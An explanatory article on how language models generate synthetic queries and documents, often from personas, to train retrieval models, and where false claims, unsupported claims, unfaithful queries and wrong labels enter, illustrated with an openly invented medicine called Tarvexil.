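# Synthetic Training Data from Personas and Queries: How Language Models Produce It and Where False Content Enters

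## What a retrieval model is trained on, and what counts as fabricated content

Synthetic training data is text that a language model writes for training another model. In search, the other model is usually a retrieval model, which finds the documents in a large collection that answer a user's query. Web search and chatbots that look things up before answering both rely on retrieval models. The language model that writes the data, called the generator, may write only the queries or both the queries and the documents. Developers often give it a persona, a short description of an imagined user, so that the queries vary. Generators misstate facts, add details nobody asked for, and sometimes supply a document that doesn't answer the query. Whether these mistakes affect the trained model depends on how it is trained, and is harder to establish than whether they occur.

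### Embeddings and training triples

Older search engines match words, so they can miss relevant documents that use different ones. Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury (2026), in *Domain-specific Information Retrieval*, give the example of a query for "bike path", which shares no term with a document about "bicycle paths". Embeddings let a search engine compare meanings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that represents a text. A well-trained model produces embeddings that are close together when the texts are related in meaning. The model computes embeddings for the whole collection in advance. When a query arrives, the model computes its embedding, and the search returns the documents with the nearest embeddings.

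Developers use triples to teach a retrieval model what "near" means. Each triple contains a query, a positive document that answers it, and a hard negative, which looks relevant but doesn't answer it. *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical example, in which a generator invented the search task, the query and both documents. The query is about how to use Microsoft Power BI for data analysis. The positive document is a Power BI tutorial, and the hard negative is an Excel tutorial. Both cover software for analysing data, so a model that had learned only to match topics would rank them about equally. A soup recipe would be a useless negative here, because almost any model can already separate it from the query.

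Relevance also depends on the task. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a collection of arguments in which one user wants similar arguments and another wants counterarguments. For the same query, one user's positive document is the other's hard negative.

### The contrastive loss

The loss is the number that training tries to make small. For one query q with positive document d⁺ and a set N of negatives, Wang and colleagues use

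L = −log ( φ(q, d⁺) / ( φ(q, d⁺) + Σ φ(q, n) ) ), where the sum runs over every n in N,

φ(q, d) = exp( cos(q, d) / τ ).

Here cos(q, d) is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The function φ turns that similarity into a positive score, and the fraction is the positive document's share of the total score. The loss is zero when that share is 1 and grows as the share shrinks. N contains the hard negative and documents that belong to other queries in the same training batch.

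The temperature τ controls how much small differences in cosine similarity affect the loss. Wang and colleagues fix it at 0.02, so the model learns mostly from hard negatives, which score close to the positive. Suppose the positive has a cosine of 0.80 with the query, the hard negative 0.75 and an unrelated document 0.30. Dividing by 0.02 gives 40, 37.5 and 15. After exponentiation, the positive has about 92% of the total and the hard negative nearly all the rest; the unrelated document's score is about 70 billion times smaller than the positive's. If the hard negative's cosine rises to 0.80, the positive's share drops to half and the loss rises from 0.08 to 0.69.

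The loss depends on the embeddings and on which document carries which label, not on whether a document is true. If the Power BI tutorial describes a menu that doesn't exist, the false sentence can affect the loss only by changing the document's embedding.

### How developers score the result

The usual score is nDCG@10. It gives credit for each relevant document in the first ten results, with less credit for lower positions, and divides the total by the credit for the best possible ordering. On a scale of 0 to 100, a query with one relevant document scores 100 if that document comes first, 63 if it comes second, 29 if it comes tenth and 0 if it comes lower.

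*BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021) is a set of 18 public datasets covering nine retrieval tasks, from fact checking to biomedical search. It is designed to test models on collections for which they had no training examples. *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) is broader, with 58 datasets in 112 languages for eight uses of embeddings, including clustering and classification, and it uses BEIR for the retrieval part. The MTEB results suggest how much training matters. On the English retrieval datasets, BERT, a widely used language model, averaged 10.6 without further training, while Contriever, which starts from BERT and adds further training, averaged 41.9.

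MTEB scores from different years aren't always comparable. In *MMTEB*, Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) expanded the collection to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages and cut the English benchmark to 41 tasks. They left out MS MARCO, a large set of Bing search queries with answer passages, because so many developers train on it.

### Why developers turned to generated examples

MS MARCO has about 530,000 training pairs, and few other retrieval datasets are close to that size. Thakur and colleagues counted training data for only 8 of 19 datasets, including MS MARCO. Creating this data requires people to write or collect queries and then read candidate documents for each one. In law or medicine, those people have to be experts, who are expensive to hire.

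A second gap is in language coverage. For the MIRACL dataset, Zhang, Thakur and colleagues (2022, *Making a MIRACL*) hired 31 annotators, interviewed each of them and checked that they were native speakers. In about five months, the annotators made over 700,000 judgments on some 77,000 queries, covering 18 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

Labelled data is even harder to get for private collections, because money alone doesn't buy access to them. In *Fine-tuning Small Language Models as Efficient Enterprise Search Relevance Labelers*, Huang, Schussheim and colleagues (2026), a team mostly at Microsoft, found no public dataset for search inside a company. Query logs often contain confidential material that human annotators aren't allowed to see. Web data is a poor substitute because "Juno release date" refers to a film on the web, but inside a company Juno may be a project or a colleague.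 The team had 923 human-labelled pairs for its own evaluation.

A generator needs none of this. It will write as many queries as the budget allows from a few documents, or from a prompt alone. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3 Embedding*, produced about 150 million synthetic pairs for Alibaba's embedding models. They could also set the task, language, length and difficulty in the prompt, which helps most in languages with few naturally occurring text pairs. Verberne and colleagues caution that generated documents may not resemble the real ones in the collection.

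### Four defects

An invented example helps distinguish the possible errors. Tarvexil is a fictional medicine. According to its leaflet, which is assumed to be accurate, adults should take one 20 mg tablet twice a day with food and never more than 40 mg in 24 hours. The leaflet contains nothing about alcohol. A developer wants training examples for a medical search engine.

| Defect | Definition | In the invented Tarvexil example |
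|---|---|---|
| False claim | A statement of fact that is untrue of the world, including a wrong number or a source that does not exist | Writing from memory, the generator produces a health page that puts the daily limit at 80 mg |
| Unsupported claim | A statement in text written from a source that the source does not contain, whether or not it is true | Told to summarise the leaflet, the generator adds that patients should avoid alcohol |
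| Unfaithful query | A query that drops, adds or changes something in the request it was meant to express | The request is for an adult's daily limit; the generator writes "Tarvexil daily limit during pregnancy" |
| Wrong label | A pair marked relevant or irrelevant when the opposite holds | For the query "Tarvexil maximum daily dose", the leaflet's paragraph on the 40 mg limit appears as the hard negative |

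Checkers need different evidence to catch each of these. They have to know the medicine to catch the 80 mg. Reading the leaflet is enough to catch the alcohol warning, but it won't show whether the warning is good advice. An unfaithful query can be caught only by comparing it with the original request, because the question about pregnancy looks sensible on its own.

Researchers often call the first two hallucination. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word first described machine translations unrelated to the source sentence, and work on summarisation then extended it to any unsupported content, true or false. But a claim can also be supported and false, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out for model answers in general. If the printer had put 400 mg on the leaflet by mistake, a faithful summary would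 repeat the error with full support from its source. Grounded generation, in which the generator writes from a supplied source, can therefore be no more accurate than the source.

In practice, the overlap between unsupported and false content may be large. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez and colleagues studied one-sentence summaries of news articles and found that over 90% of the additions the article didn't support were also wrong. That figure shouldn't be applied to current generators, which have far more correct knowledge to add than the summarisers of 2020.

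"Fabricated content" here covers false claims, unsupported claims and the details that an unfaithful query adds. It does not cover wrong labels, because every word in a mislabeled pair may be true. Of the four defects, only a wrong label enters the loss directly. *ARHN* (2026) describes how training pushes a relevant passage's embedding away from the query when that passage is among the negatives.

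Human-labelled data also contains wrong labels, which makes it an unreliable standard for judging generated labels. The people who labelled MS MARCO saw a few passages per query and picked the relevant ones, and developers then treated everything else as irrelevant. Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used two language models in succession to look for relevant passages among the hard negatives of a popular training collection. By their counts, 326,301 of the 485,823 MS MARCO examples had at least one such passage, which is 67%, although their text gives the maximum as 56%.

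Lyu and colleagues describe a labelling error made by a model. The query was whether paying extra on a mortgage would let the borrower postpone later payments, and the document explained why it would not. The model marked the document as a hard negative because the document didn't help the borrower carry out the plan. Revised instructions fixed the label.

### Fiction is not a false claim

Generated text includes many fictional people, most of them harmless. For example, an arithmetic problem might begin with a driver called Marta who covers 120 km at 60 km/h. No reader will conclude that Marta exists, because she is an openly fictional premise, supposed only for the exercise. A persona such as "a retired nurse who keeps bees" is the same kind of premise, and so is Tarvexil.

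A statement is a false claim if it is untrue and the text presents it as fact. An arithmetic problem can invent a driver named Marta without making a false claim, but a generated encyclopedia entry stating that she won a rally in 2019 makes one. Fictional texts can also contain false claims about the real world. If Marta stops in a word problem to boil water "at 90 °C, as always at sea level", the claim about water is false even though the driver is fictional. Documents that a generator writes on request in the style of a news report or a company's annual accounts are harder to classify. The developer who wrote the prompt knows that the company is imaginary, but the document may not indicate this, and a model trained on it receives only the text.

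### Four kinds of study

In a training comparison, researchers change only the training data and compare the resulting models' scores. In a clean example, Lyu and colleagues paired 10,000 MS MARCO documents once with real Bing queries and once with generated ones, labelled both sets the same way and trained the same model on each. The model trained on generated queries scored slightly higher on BEIR, at 42.87 against 42.18. This is evidence about how useful the queries are for search, but not about whether the content is true, because nDCG@10 measures how well a model finds the marked documents, whatever they contain. Comparisons between models from different developers are even weaker evidence, since either model may have been trained on the test data; *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) warns that nobody can rule this out with public benchmarks.

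In an audit, people or other models count the defects in generated examples. Seven annotators did this for 150 of Lyu and colleagues' query-document pairs. The labelling model had marked 87 of these pairs as positive or hard negative, and the annotators agreed with 72 of those labels. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other about relevance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so some of the 15 mismatches are probably matters of opinion. An audit gives an error rate for one generator with one set of prompts, but it doesn't show how those errors would affect a model trained on them.

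To test how an error affects a trained model, researchers add a known falsehood to the training documents and check whether the model's behaviour changes. Comparison with a control model trained without the falsehood can establish cause and effect, which an audit can't. But the experiment is less realistic, because the researchers choose how often the falsehood appears, while a stray error in real synthetic data may appear just once. The effect also depends on the kind of model. A chatbot trained on a wrong dose can state it to a patient, whereas a retrieval model produces only embeddings, so the error could show up only as a change in which documents it ranks first.

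Researchers test a safeguard, such as a filter or a supplied source, by running the same process with and without it. Thakur and colleagues, for example, relabelled wrongly marked passages as positives and retrained, and one small retrieval model's BEIR score rose from 50.8 to 51.5. How much such a test can show depends on what the researchers measure. A filter that raises search scores may leave every false dosage in place, and researchers would find this only by counting the false claims before and after filtering.

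## How personas are made and used to write queries for real documents

A language model given the same prompt many times tends to write similar texts. Random sampling usually changes the wording only slightly. To get varied queries, developers have to change the prompt. In grounded generation, the source document already differs between prompts, and a persona lets developers vary the person asking as well.

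In 2022, InPars prompted GPT-3 with a document and a few example pairs to write a matching query, varying only the document between prompts. Promptagator, released by Google researchers the same year, used examples from the target task so that the queries would suit it.

### Persona Hub

The best-known source of personas is Persona Hub, from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Ge, Chan and colleagues (*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, 2024) started from RedPajama v2, a public collection of web text. They gave a language model one text at a time and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. The model proposed a paediatric nurse for a clinical guideline on injections for children, and a fan of online battle games for a poll about mobile games. Each persona is a sentence or two long, and detailed texts tend to produce detailed personas.

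This method rarely produces personas such as a small child or a beggar, because few web pages suggest them as likely readers. To add such personas, the team gave the model an existing persona and asked who was close to that person. Given the nurse, the model named a chronically ill child who needs regular injections, a colleague, and a sales representative for a medical supplier. Given a shelter worker, it could name a beggar. The team ran six rounds of this, a number taken from "six degrees of separation", the idea that short chains of acquaintance connect any two people.

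By then the collection held billions of personas, including many near-copies, which the team removed in two passes. The first used MinHash, a fast way to estimate how many words two texts share, with a similarity threshold of 0.9. The second compared embeddings and dropped personas whose cosine similarity was above 0.9. Simple rules removed low-quality descriptions, which left 1,015,863,523 personas. A threshold of 0.9 removes little more than rewordings, and Ge and colleagues suggest a stricter one, such as 0.5, for developers who need fewer but more distinct personas.

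The number of personas in Persona Hub equals about 13% of the world's population, but they aren't a sample of it. How often a type of person appears depends on what people publish on the web and which readers the model describes for it. Most users have only part of the collection. The team first released 200,000 personas, then added 370 million "expert" personas in February 2025.

Ge and colleagues describe three ways to put a persona into a prompt:

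- In zero-shot prompting, the generator gets only the task and the persona, for example a request for a hard maths problem that suits a chemical kinetics researcher.
- In few-shot prompting, the generator also sees some finished problems, which show it the expected form and difficulty.
- In persona-enhanced few-shot prompting, each finished problem comes with a persona that fits it, so the generator can see how the person should affect the text.

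The last style takes more work because every example needs a persona. For chatbot requests, the team took real requests from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, and had a model infer who might have written each one. They write that the results resemble real users' requests more closely, but give no measurement of this.

The main evidence that persona-generated data is useful comes from mathematics. The researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 1.07 million generated problems, and it solved 64.9% of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The base model's developer had released its own instruction-tuned model of the same size, which solved 49.6%. The comparison doesn't show that the personas caused this large difference, because the researchers didn't also train the same model on as many problems written without personas.

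### What a persona inherits from a false source

This procedure does not check whether the web texts are true. One of the team's own examples uses text from the 2023 announcement of LK-99, a material that its discoverers said was a superconductor at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to at least 127 °C. Other laboratories tried to reproduce the result and failed.

From this text, the model produced a persona of a condensed matter physicist who specialises in superconductivity and would want to follow the development of LK-99 and its "unique properties". The physicist is a fictional premise and therefore can't be false. The persona keeps the material's name and a hint that it is special, but omits the temperature and the proposed mechanism, which involved the material shrinking by 0.48%. It also doesn't include the claim that LK-99 superconducts, so a reader couldn't learn this from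 it.

The false claim could still come back when a generator uses the persona. Ge and colleagues also produced informative articles by telling a generator to assume a persona's role, such as a horticulturist's, and draw on that person's knowledge. A generator in the role of the LK-99 physicist would have to fill in the science from what it learned in training. It might include the failed replications, or it might leave them out and repeat the announcement as fact. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination limits the quality of what models write this way.

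False content is less serious in a search query. If the generator wrote "how does LK-99 superconduct at room temperature", the query would contain a false assumption, but people do type such queries, and a good search engine should return a page explaining that the claim failed. Paired with that page as the positive document, the query would be a useful training example. The main risk is that the positive document is the original announcement instead, which depends on the document collection and the labels rather than on the persona.

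### Personas from population statistics

To make Nemotron-Personas, NVIDIA began with census data instead of web pages. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) describe it in *NeMo Data Designer* as ten regional datasets for places with about 2.4 billion inhabitants in total. The US dataset has one million records and covers more than 560 occupations.

NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes how the company builds each record in four stages. It first draws scores for five personality traits from a bell curve and replaces each score with a prepared description, such as "Curious and appreciative of art". It then draws age, sex, education, occupation, marital status and location from a probabilistic graphical model, a statistical model of how these attributes depend on one another. Drawing each attribute separately could produce, in NVIDIA's example, a three-year-old surgeon who has been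 married for 30 years. In the third stage, a language model writes the person's cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies. In the fourth, it turns all of this into nine short descriptions, including one of the person's finances and one of their health.

So the statistics cover only each persona's basic attributes, such as occupation and state. A developer can expect roughly the right number of retired electricians in Pennsylvania, but the language model invents what they cook and which illnesses they have. These details are harmless as premises for queries, but it would be a mistake to treat them as information about real electricians.

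Without the skeleton, models fall back on their own defaults. Greco and colleagues report that a language model working alone failed to reproduce even the age distribution of the US population. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five language models the same 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked for a person to match each set, with age, sex, race and other attributes. On average, 99% of GPT-4o's personas were white and 0.1% were politically conservative. Women made up 26% of GPT-4o's personas and 91% of GPT-3.5's. Since both models had the same questionnaire answers, the difference must come from the models. Both are old, and current models may have other defaults.

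Starting from official statistics reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, compared the million records of the Korean dataset with official figures. Age, sex and province matched closely when Bae looked at them one at a time. Combinations of attributes were less reliable:

- The link between a person's field of study and their occupation was much too weak. Bae measured it with Cramér's V, which is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one, and got 0.08 for the dataset against 0.24 in a survey of Korean graduates.
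- The share of people in military service was a flat 1.1–1.7%, where Bae's baseline from conscription data was 26–29%.
- Women's share of male-dominated occupation groups was two to three times the official figure. This finding is less firm, because the overall verdict on sex and occupation changed with the way Bae sorted 2,120 free-text job titles into official categories.

NVIDIA had disclosed the likely reason in its documentation, which states that sex, income, education and field of study each affect occupation independently in the Korean model. The error is in the proportions rather than in any single persona, since women do work in these jobs. It could carry over into training data as too many queries of one kind and too few of another, such as hardly any about military leave. Neither Bae nor Greco and colleagues tested whether a more accurate population leads to better search queries.

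### A corpus that stores queries with each persona

Users of Persona Hub and Nemotron-Personas have to supply their own queries. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (Žatuchin and Dzemesjuk, 2026) presents PersonaGen-1M, a corpus that includes them. It contains 1,031,732 imagined buyers and 5,160,046 search queries, usually five per buyer. The corpus is intended for market research. A company can send the queries to chatbots and count how often the chatbots recommend each brand.

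The personas began as about 40 million descriptions from four public collections, including Persona Hub and the US Nemotron set. Removing near-duplicates left about one million, which suggests that published persona collections overlap a lot. A language model, Grok-4-1-fast, then expanded each remaining description into a profile with goals, problems, trusted sources and typical queries.

The profiles don't always fit their queries. In 112,850 profiles, about 11%, the buyer is under 13 years old. One example query, "best stacking blocks for 1 year old", is realistic, but a parent would type it. The persona is wrong, probably because the model confused the person who needs the product with the person searching for it. Žatuchin and Dzemesjuk treat most of these personas as parents or carers and estimate a new age for them.

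They did not compare the queries with real search logs, and they know of no published work that does so for persona-based queries. Outsiders can inspect only a subset of about 15,000 personas unless they request the full corpus. Žatuchin runs the company that funded the work, and that company sells analytics in this market.

The corpus also has no documents, so it can't train a retrieval model by itself. Somebody would first have to find a positive document for each query, and for some queries the collection may not have one. Generating each query from a document avoids that problem, but the generator has then read the document and a real searcher hasn't. It can therefore ask about exactly what the document contains, in the same words. A persona should make the query sound more like one from someone who hasn't read the document.

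### The Qwen3 Embedding recipe

For Alibaba's Qwen3 Embedding models, Zhang and colleagues started from documents and used Persona Hub to vary the queries. They used Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, to generate four types of text pair, for retrieval, translation, sentence similarity and classification. They made each retrieval pair in the following steps.

1. The developers take a real passage from the multilingual text they had used to train the Qwen3 language models.
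2. A retrieval model searches Persona Hub for the five personas most relevant to the passage.
3. The first prompt contains the passage, the five personas and three worked examples. The generator picks the persona most likely to be interested in the passage. It then picks a type of question that this person might ask: keywords, acquiring knowledge, a summary, yes or no, or background. Finally it picks a difficulty: high school, university or PhD.
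4. The second prompt contains the passage, the chosen persona and a list of requirements. These are the question type and difficulty from the previous step, plus a length in words and a language that the developers set. The generator writes a query from the persona's point of view.
5. The query and the passage become a training pair, with the passage as the positive document.

The query can be in a different language from the passage. For example, a Finnish passage can get an English query, which trains the model to search across languages.

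The developers used all four types of pairs, roughly 150 million in total, for a first, rough stage of training. For the second stage, they sampled pairs at random and kept those whose query and passage had a cosine similarity above 0.7. This score measures how close the two texts are in meaning, but not whether the passage supports every detail in the query. About 12 million pairs passed, and the developers combined them with about 7 million labelled pairs from existing datasets such as MS MARCO.

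### One leaflet through both prompts

The leaflet for the invented medicine Tarvexil can show where errors enter. Suppose it is a real document in the collection and the passage is its two sentences on adult doses, which give 20 mg twice a day and a maximum of 40 mg in 24 hours. The outputs below are also invented, except for the nurse persona, which is one of Persona Hub's published examples.

| Step | Result for the leaflet | What could go wrong |
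|---|---|---|
| Retrieve five personas | A paediatric nurse who gives injections, a pharmacist, a son who manages his father's tablets, a pharmacology student, a drug company's sales representative | A persona may fit the topic but need information that the passage lacks |
| First prompt | The nurse; acquiring knowledge; university level | The generator may choose a persona or a difficulty that two short sentences can't satisfy |
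| Second prompt, with a length of 12 words in English | "What is the highest dose of Tarvexil an adult can take daily?" | The generator may add details from the persona or from its own memory |

This query is good because the leaflet answers it. But because the persona is a nurse who treats children, the generator could easily have written "How much Tarvexil can I safely give a child in one day?" instead. Such a nurse would ask that question, and it contains no false statement, but the leaflet gives a dose only for adults. The persona would therefore have caused the pair to have a wrong label.

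The difficulty setting can cause a different error. If the generator had chosen PhD level, it would have had to write an expert question from two sentences of dosing instructions. It might have written "How does Tarvexil's short half-life explain the need for strict twice-daily dosing?" The leaflet doesn't mention a half-life, which is the time the body takes to clear half of the drug. The generator would have added this from memory or made it up, so the query would contain an unsupported claim even though the document is real. A long word count could have a similar effect, because the generator has to fill the space.

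The second prompt wouldn't prevent either mistake, because it only requires a query that someone could use to retrieve the passage, even if the passage doesn't answer it. Both faulty queries name Tarvexil, so a search engine would find the leaflet from either one.

How much damage they do depends on the other documents in the training batch, which serve as negatives. Suppose one of them is a page about Tarvexil doses for children. It answers the nurse's question better than the leaflet does, but the loss would push it away from the query. Zhang and colleagues partly protect against this with a loss that ignores a negative if its similarity to the query is more than 0.1 above that of the positive document. If the leaflet scores 0.70 and the children's page 0.81, the loss ignores the page. At 0.78 the page stays, and the model learns to rank it lower. Two pages about the same medicine will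 rarely land in the same batch when there are 150 million pairs, so a single mistake of this kind probably does little harm. A systematic mistake by the generator, such as writing queries about children whenever the persona is a paediatric nurse, could do more.

In this recipe, the documents stay as people wrote them, so the generator can't put a false dose into the leaflet and can only go wrong by writing a bad query for it.

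### What the synthetic pairs added

Zhang and colleagues tested their training data on the smallest model, which has 600 million parameters. The scores below are averages over all tasks in each benchmark, not only retrieval.

| Training of the 0.6B model | Multilingual MTEB | English MTEB | Code MTEB |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only, all synthetic | 58.49 | 60.63 | 66.79 |
| Without synthetic data | 61.21 | 65.59 | 74.58 |
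| Complete | 64.33 | 70.70 | 75.41 |

The synthetic data raised the multilingual score by about 3 points, the English score by about 5, and the code score by less than 1. Synthetic data alone did worse than the labelled data, but its score of 58.49 is still close to those of some well-known older models. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, for example, scored 58.93 on the same benchmark.

This is decent evidence that the synthetic pairs helped, but weak evidence about why. Removing them also removes most of the training data by volume, and the team didn't try replacing them with a similar number of pairs from other sources, such as question-and-answer forums. The team also removed all four types of pair together, though only the retrieval pairs are described as using personas. The published comparison doesn't include retrieval pairs written without personas, which would have shown what Persona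 Hub contributed.

A smaller project, *CustomIR* (Paull, 2025), has the same gap. Paull had GPT-4o write queries for 10,077 emails from the collapsed energy company Enron and 1,678 Slack messages from Paull's own firm. The paper's "query personas" are styles of searching, such as keywords or open-ended questions, rather than imagined people. Training on the query-document pairs raised the small Qwen3 model's nDCG@10 from 64.8 to 66.0 on the emails and from 68.5 to 71.1 on the Slack messages. GPT-4o also wrote the test queries, so part of the gain may come from learning how GPT-4o phrases queries.

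To find hard negatives, Paull ran each query through BM25, a standard word-matching method, and took the top results. A language model then judged 32% of the email negatives and 20% of the Slack negatives to be relevant to the query. In office email, for example, ten messages may discuss the same meeting. A query written from one of them may also fit the other nine, which were not in the generator's input. So a query can be faithful to its source and still lead to wrong labels when the developer picks negatives.

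Removing these wrong negatives raised nDCG@10 on the emails from 65.2 to 66.0. On the Slack messages, nDCG@10 fell from 71.7 to 71.1, although the model found more of the relevant messages within the first ten results.

### Do personas make the text more varied?

Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, tested whether personas add variety. One of their measures is the compression ratio, the size of a set of texts divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher ratio means less variety.

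They first compared two sets of chatbot requests that people had written with two sets that models had written using Persona Hub. The human sets had compression ratios of 2.47 and 2.58, and the persona-based sets had 2.84 and 3.20. The persona-based sets were also more repetitive on the four other measures. Personas therefore didn't make the generated requests as varied as the human ones. They may still have added some variety, but we can't tell from this comparison because it included no requests that a model had written without personas.

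The second experiment included that comparison. The team had models respond to 100 creative writing tasks as each of 100 personas from Persona Hub, using both the full persona and a version cut to its first clause. For example, "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy and press releases for influencers" became "a PR manager". (This design gives 10,000 responses for each version, although the paper gives 100,000.) The table shows the compression ratios for the two larger models. Human responses to the same tasks had a ratio of 2.51.

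| Model | No persona | Short persona | Full persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2.77 | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with a word limit | 2.57 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.36 | 2.30 | 2.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3, with a word limit | 2.29 | 2.24 | 2.20 |

Personas helped a little, and short ones worked almost as well as full ones. For Llama, limiting the length of the response had a much larger effect than adding a persona. Kambhatla and colleagues conclude that personas help especially in larger models, but their figures are mixed. The compression ratio improved more for the Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters than for the one with 70 billion. On a measure that counts long phrases repeated across responses, personas made all three Llama models worse and only DeepSeek-V3 better.

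These measures mostly capture wording. Two queries can use different words for the same need, or nearly the same words for different needs, as with the doses for adults and for children. Ge and colleagues compared meaning instead, using embeddings of maths problems. Even when two personas had a similarity of 0.9, most of the resulting problems had a similarity of only 0.6 to 0.75. That result is more encouraging, but it also lacks a comparison with problems written without personas.

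Both teams found that personas matter less when the rest of the prompt is more specific. In Ge and colleagues' test, the problems became more alike when the prompt required them to be about finance and probability. Kambhatla and colleagues found that responses for full and short personas resembled each other more when the task description was longer, with a modest correlation of 0.36. The Qwen3 prompt is far more specific than either team's because it contains a whole passage and sets the question type, difficulty and length. Most of the variety in its queries therefore probably comes from the passages and settings, and the persona may add little. However, neither team tested search queries, and one study of persona prompts for search covered only queries about cars.

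## Prompts that invent the task, the query and the documents

In the Qwen3 recipe, the generator writes only a query for a passage that a person has already written. Wang and colleagues at Microsoft gave their generator no passage, so it has to invent the kind of search, the query and the documents. Earlier methods such as InPars needed a collection of documents, but with this method developers can produce examples for tasks and languages in which they have none.

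### The two steps

The first prompt asks for about 20 retrieval tasks, each in one sentence, and gives a few examples, such as finding documents that help verify or refute a scientific claim. Each task has to specify what the query is and which documents the user wants, and should cover a wide range of queries. GPT-4 replied with tasks such as finding a company's financial reports from its stock ticker symbol.

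The second prompt goes out in a new session and contains one of these tasks. The generator now writes a query, a positive document and a hard negative. Before sending the prompt, the developers' program fills several blanks at random:

- how common the query is: common, long-tail (rare) or extremely long-tail
- the query's length: under 5 words, 5 to 15 words, or at least 10 words
- its clarity: clear, understandable with some effort, or ambiguous
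- the minimum length of each document: 50, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 words
- the education a reader needs: high school, college or PhD
- the language, with widely used languages drawn more often

Each task has 486 combinations, not counting language. Wang and colleagues also tried asking for the task and the example in a single prompt, but the results were less varied.

The tasks fall into six groups: ordinary search with a short query and a long document, classification, matching two short texts, matching two long texts, matching sentences with similar meanings, and matching translations. Each group has its own prompt. The last two groups skip the first step, inventing a task, because their task is always the same.

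The team generated 500,000 examples with 150,000 different task instructions in 93 languages. GPT-4 wrote about three quarters of the examples, and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the rest. This used about 180 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The 75 languages with the fewest resources got about 1,000 examples each.

Wang and colleagues describe only two clean-up steps. They discarded output that didn't fit the required format, and they removed exact duplicates. Neither step tests whether a document is true, or even whether the positive document answers the query. Wang and colleagues note that some of the GPT-3.5-Turbo output broke the prompt's rules, but they kept it because they judged the overall quality acceptable.

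A recipe published in this much detail is good evidence of what the developers asked for and what they checked, but it doesn't show how often the output was false, which requires counting errors. Wang and colleagues print six examples, one per group, and describe them as random samples. That is better than a hand-picked selection, but six examples are far too few to estimate the error rate. Even if all six were free of errors, and we treat them as one random sample, the true error rate could be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level.

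### What the generator had to remember about Power BI

The Power BI triple is one of those six samples. Its task was to find tutorials, guides or user experiences about a piece of software, given its name. The table shows which parts the prompt specified and which the generator had to supply.

| Part of the example | Settled by the prompt | Supplied by the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The task, and a range for length, clarity and rarity | The product, Power BI, and the purpose, data analysis |
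| Positive document: general form | Relevant to the query, with a minimum length | A beginners' tutorial |
| Positive document: the steps | Nothing specific | Signing in with a Microsoft account, starting a project with a "Wizard" on the left-hand toolbar, importing data with "Get Data", dragging and dropping to make charts |
| Positive document: other facts | Nothing specific | Support for Excel and CSV files, and an "Ask a Question" feature for confused users |
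| Hard negative | Apparently relevant, with some useful information, but less useful than the positive document | An Excel tutorial that mentions VLOOKUP and pivot tables and advertises an "Advanced Data Analysis" course |

The task calls for the name of a program, so "Microsoft Power BI" would have been enough, but the generator wrote the query "How to use Microsoft Power BI for data analysis". This query is unfaithful by the definition used here, but harmless because the tutorial answers it.

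The tutorial is riskier because almost every sentence describes how a real product works, and the generator produced it without a manual. A reader would have to open Power BI to find out whether the left-hand toolbar has a wizard, because the sentence about the wizard is as fluent and specific as the one about "Get Data". The course in the Excel document is even harder to check because the document doesn't name the company that offers it.

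The prompt's settings probably affect how much information the generator has to supply from its training. A 500-word document needs more details than a 50-word one, which can stay general. Documents on a rare topic at PhD level should be less accurate than those on a common topic at high-school level, because the training data will contain less about the rare topic. Wang and colleagues chose these settings for variety and didn't report how quality differed between them.

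### When a false fact also makes the label wrong

An imaginary wizard doesn't make the Power BI tutorial's label wrong. In some of the other groups, the label depends on the fact itself.

One of the printed samples for matching short texts asks which film a given line comes from. The generator wrote "I'm going to make him an offer he can't refuse" and correctly paired it with *The Godfather*. If it had named the wrong film, the pair would have been mislabeled, and training would have moved the quotation's embedding closer to that film's. The same applies to two example tasks in the prompt, matching a word with its definition and matching a notable person with their occupation. False claims can therefore enter the contrastive loss directly in tasks where the "document" is little more than the answer.

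The sample for long texts is closer to the Power BI case. It pairs two invented legal briefs about faulty products. The second is addressed to a California state court but relies on 28 U.S.C. § 1332, the statute that lets federal courts hear disputes between citizens of different states. The statute is real, but the generator used it in the wrong court. The briefs still work as a training pair because both make much the same argument about negligence, but the second would mislead a law student about American procedure.

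### The trouble with inventing a hard negative

The rule for the hard negative is difficult to follow because the document has to look relevant and contain some useful information, but be less useful or less comprehensive than the positive document. For Power BI, the generator did this by writing about another program, but such an easy substitute isn't always available.

Take the invented medicine Tarvexil again, with the query "Tarvexil maximum daily dose" and a positive document that correctly gives 40 mg. The generator could write any of these as the hard negative:

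- A page about the maximum dose of another medicine. The label is right, but the different name makes the page fairly easy to reject.
- A page about how to store Tarvexil. The label is right and the example is harder.
- A shorter page that gives the 40 mg limit and leaves out the advice to take the tablets with food. It is less comprehensive, as the prompt requires, but it answers the query. The label is wrong.
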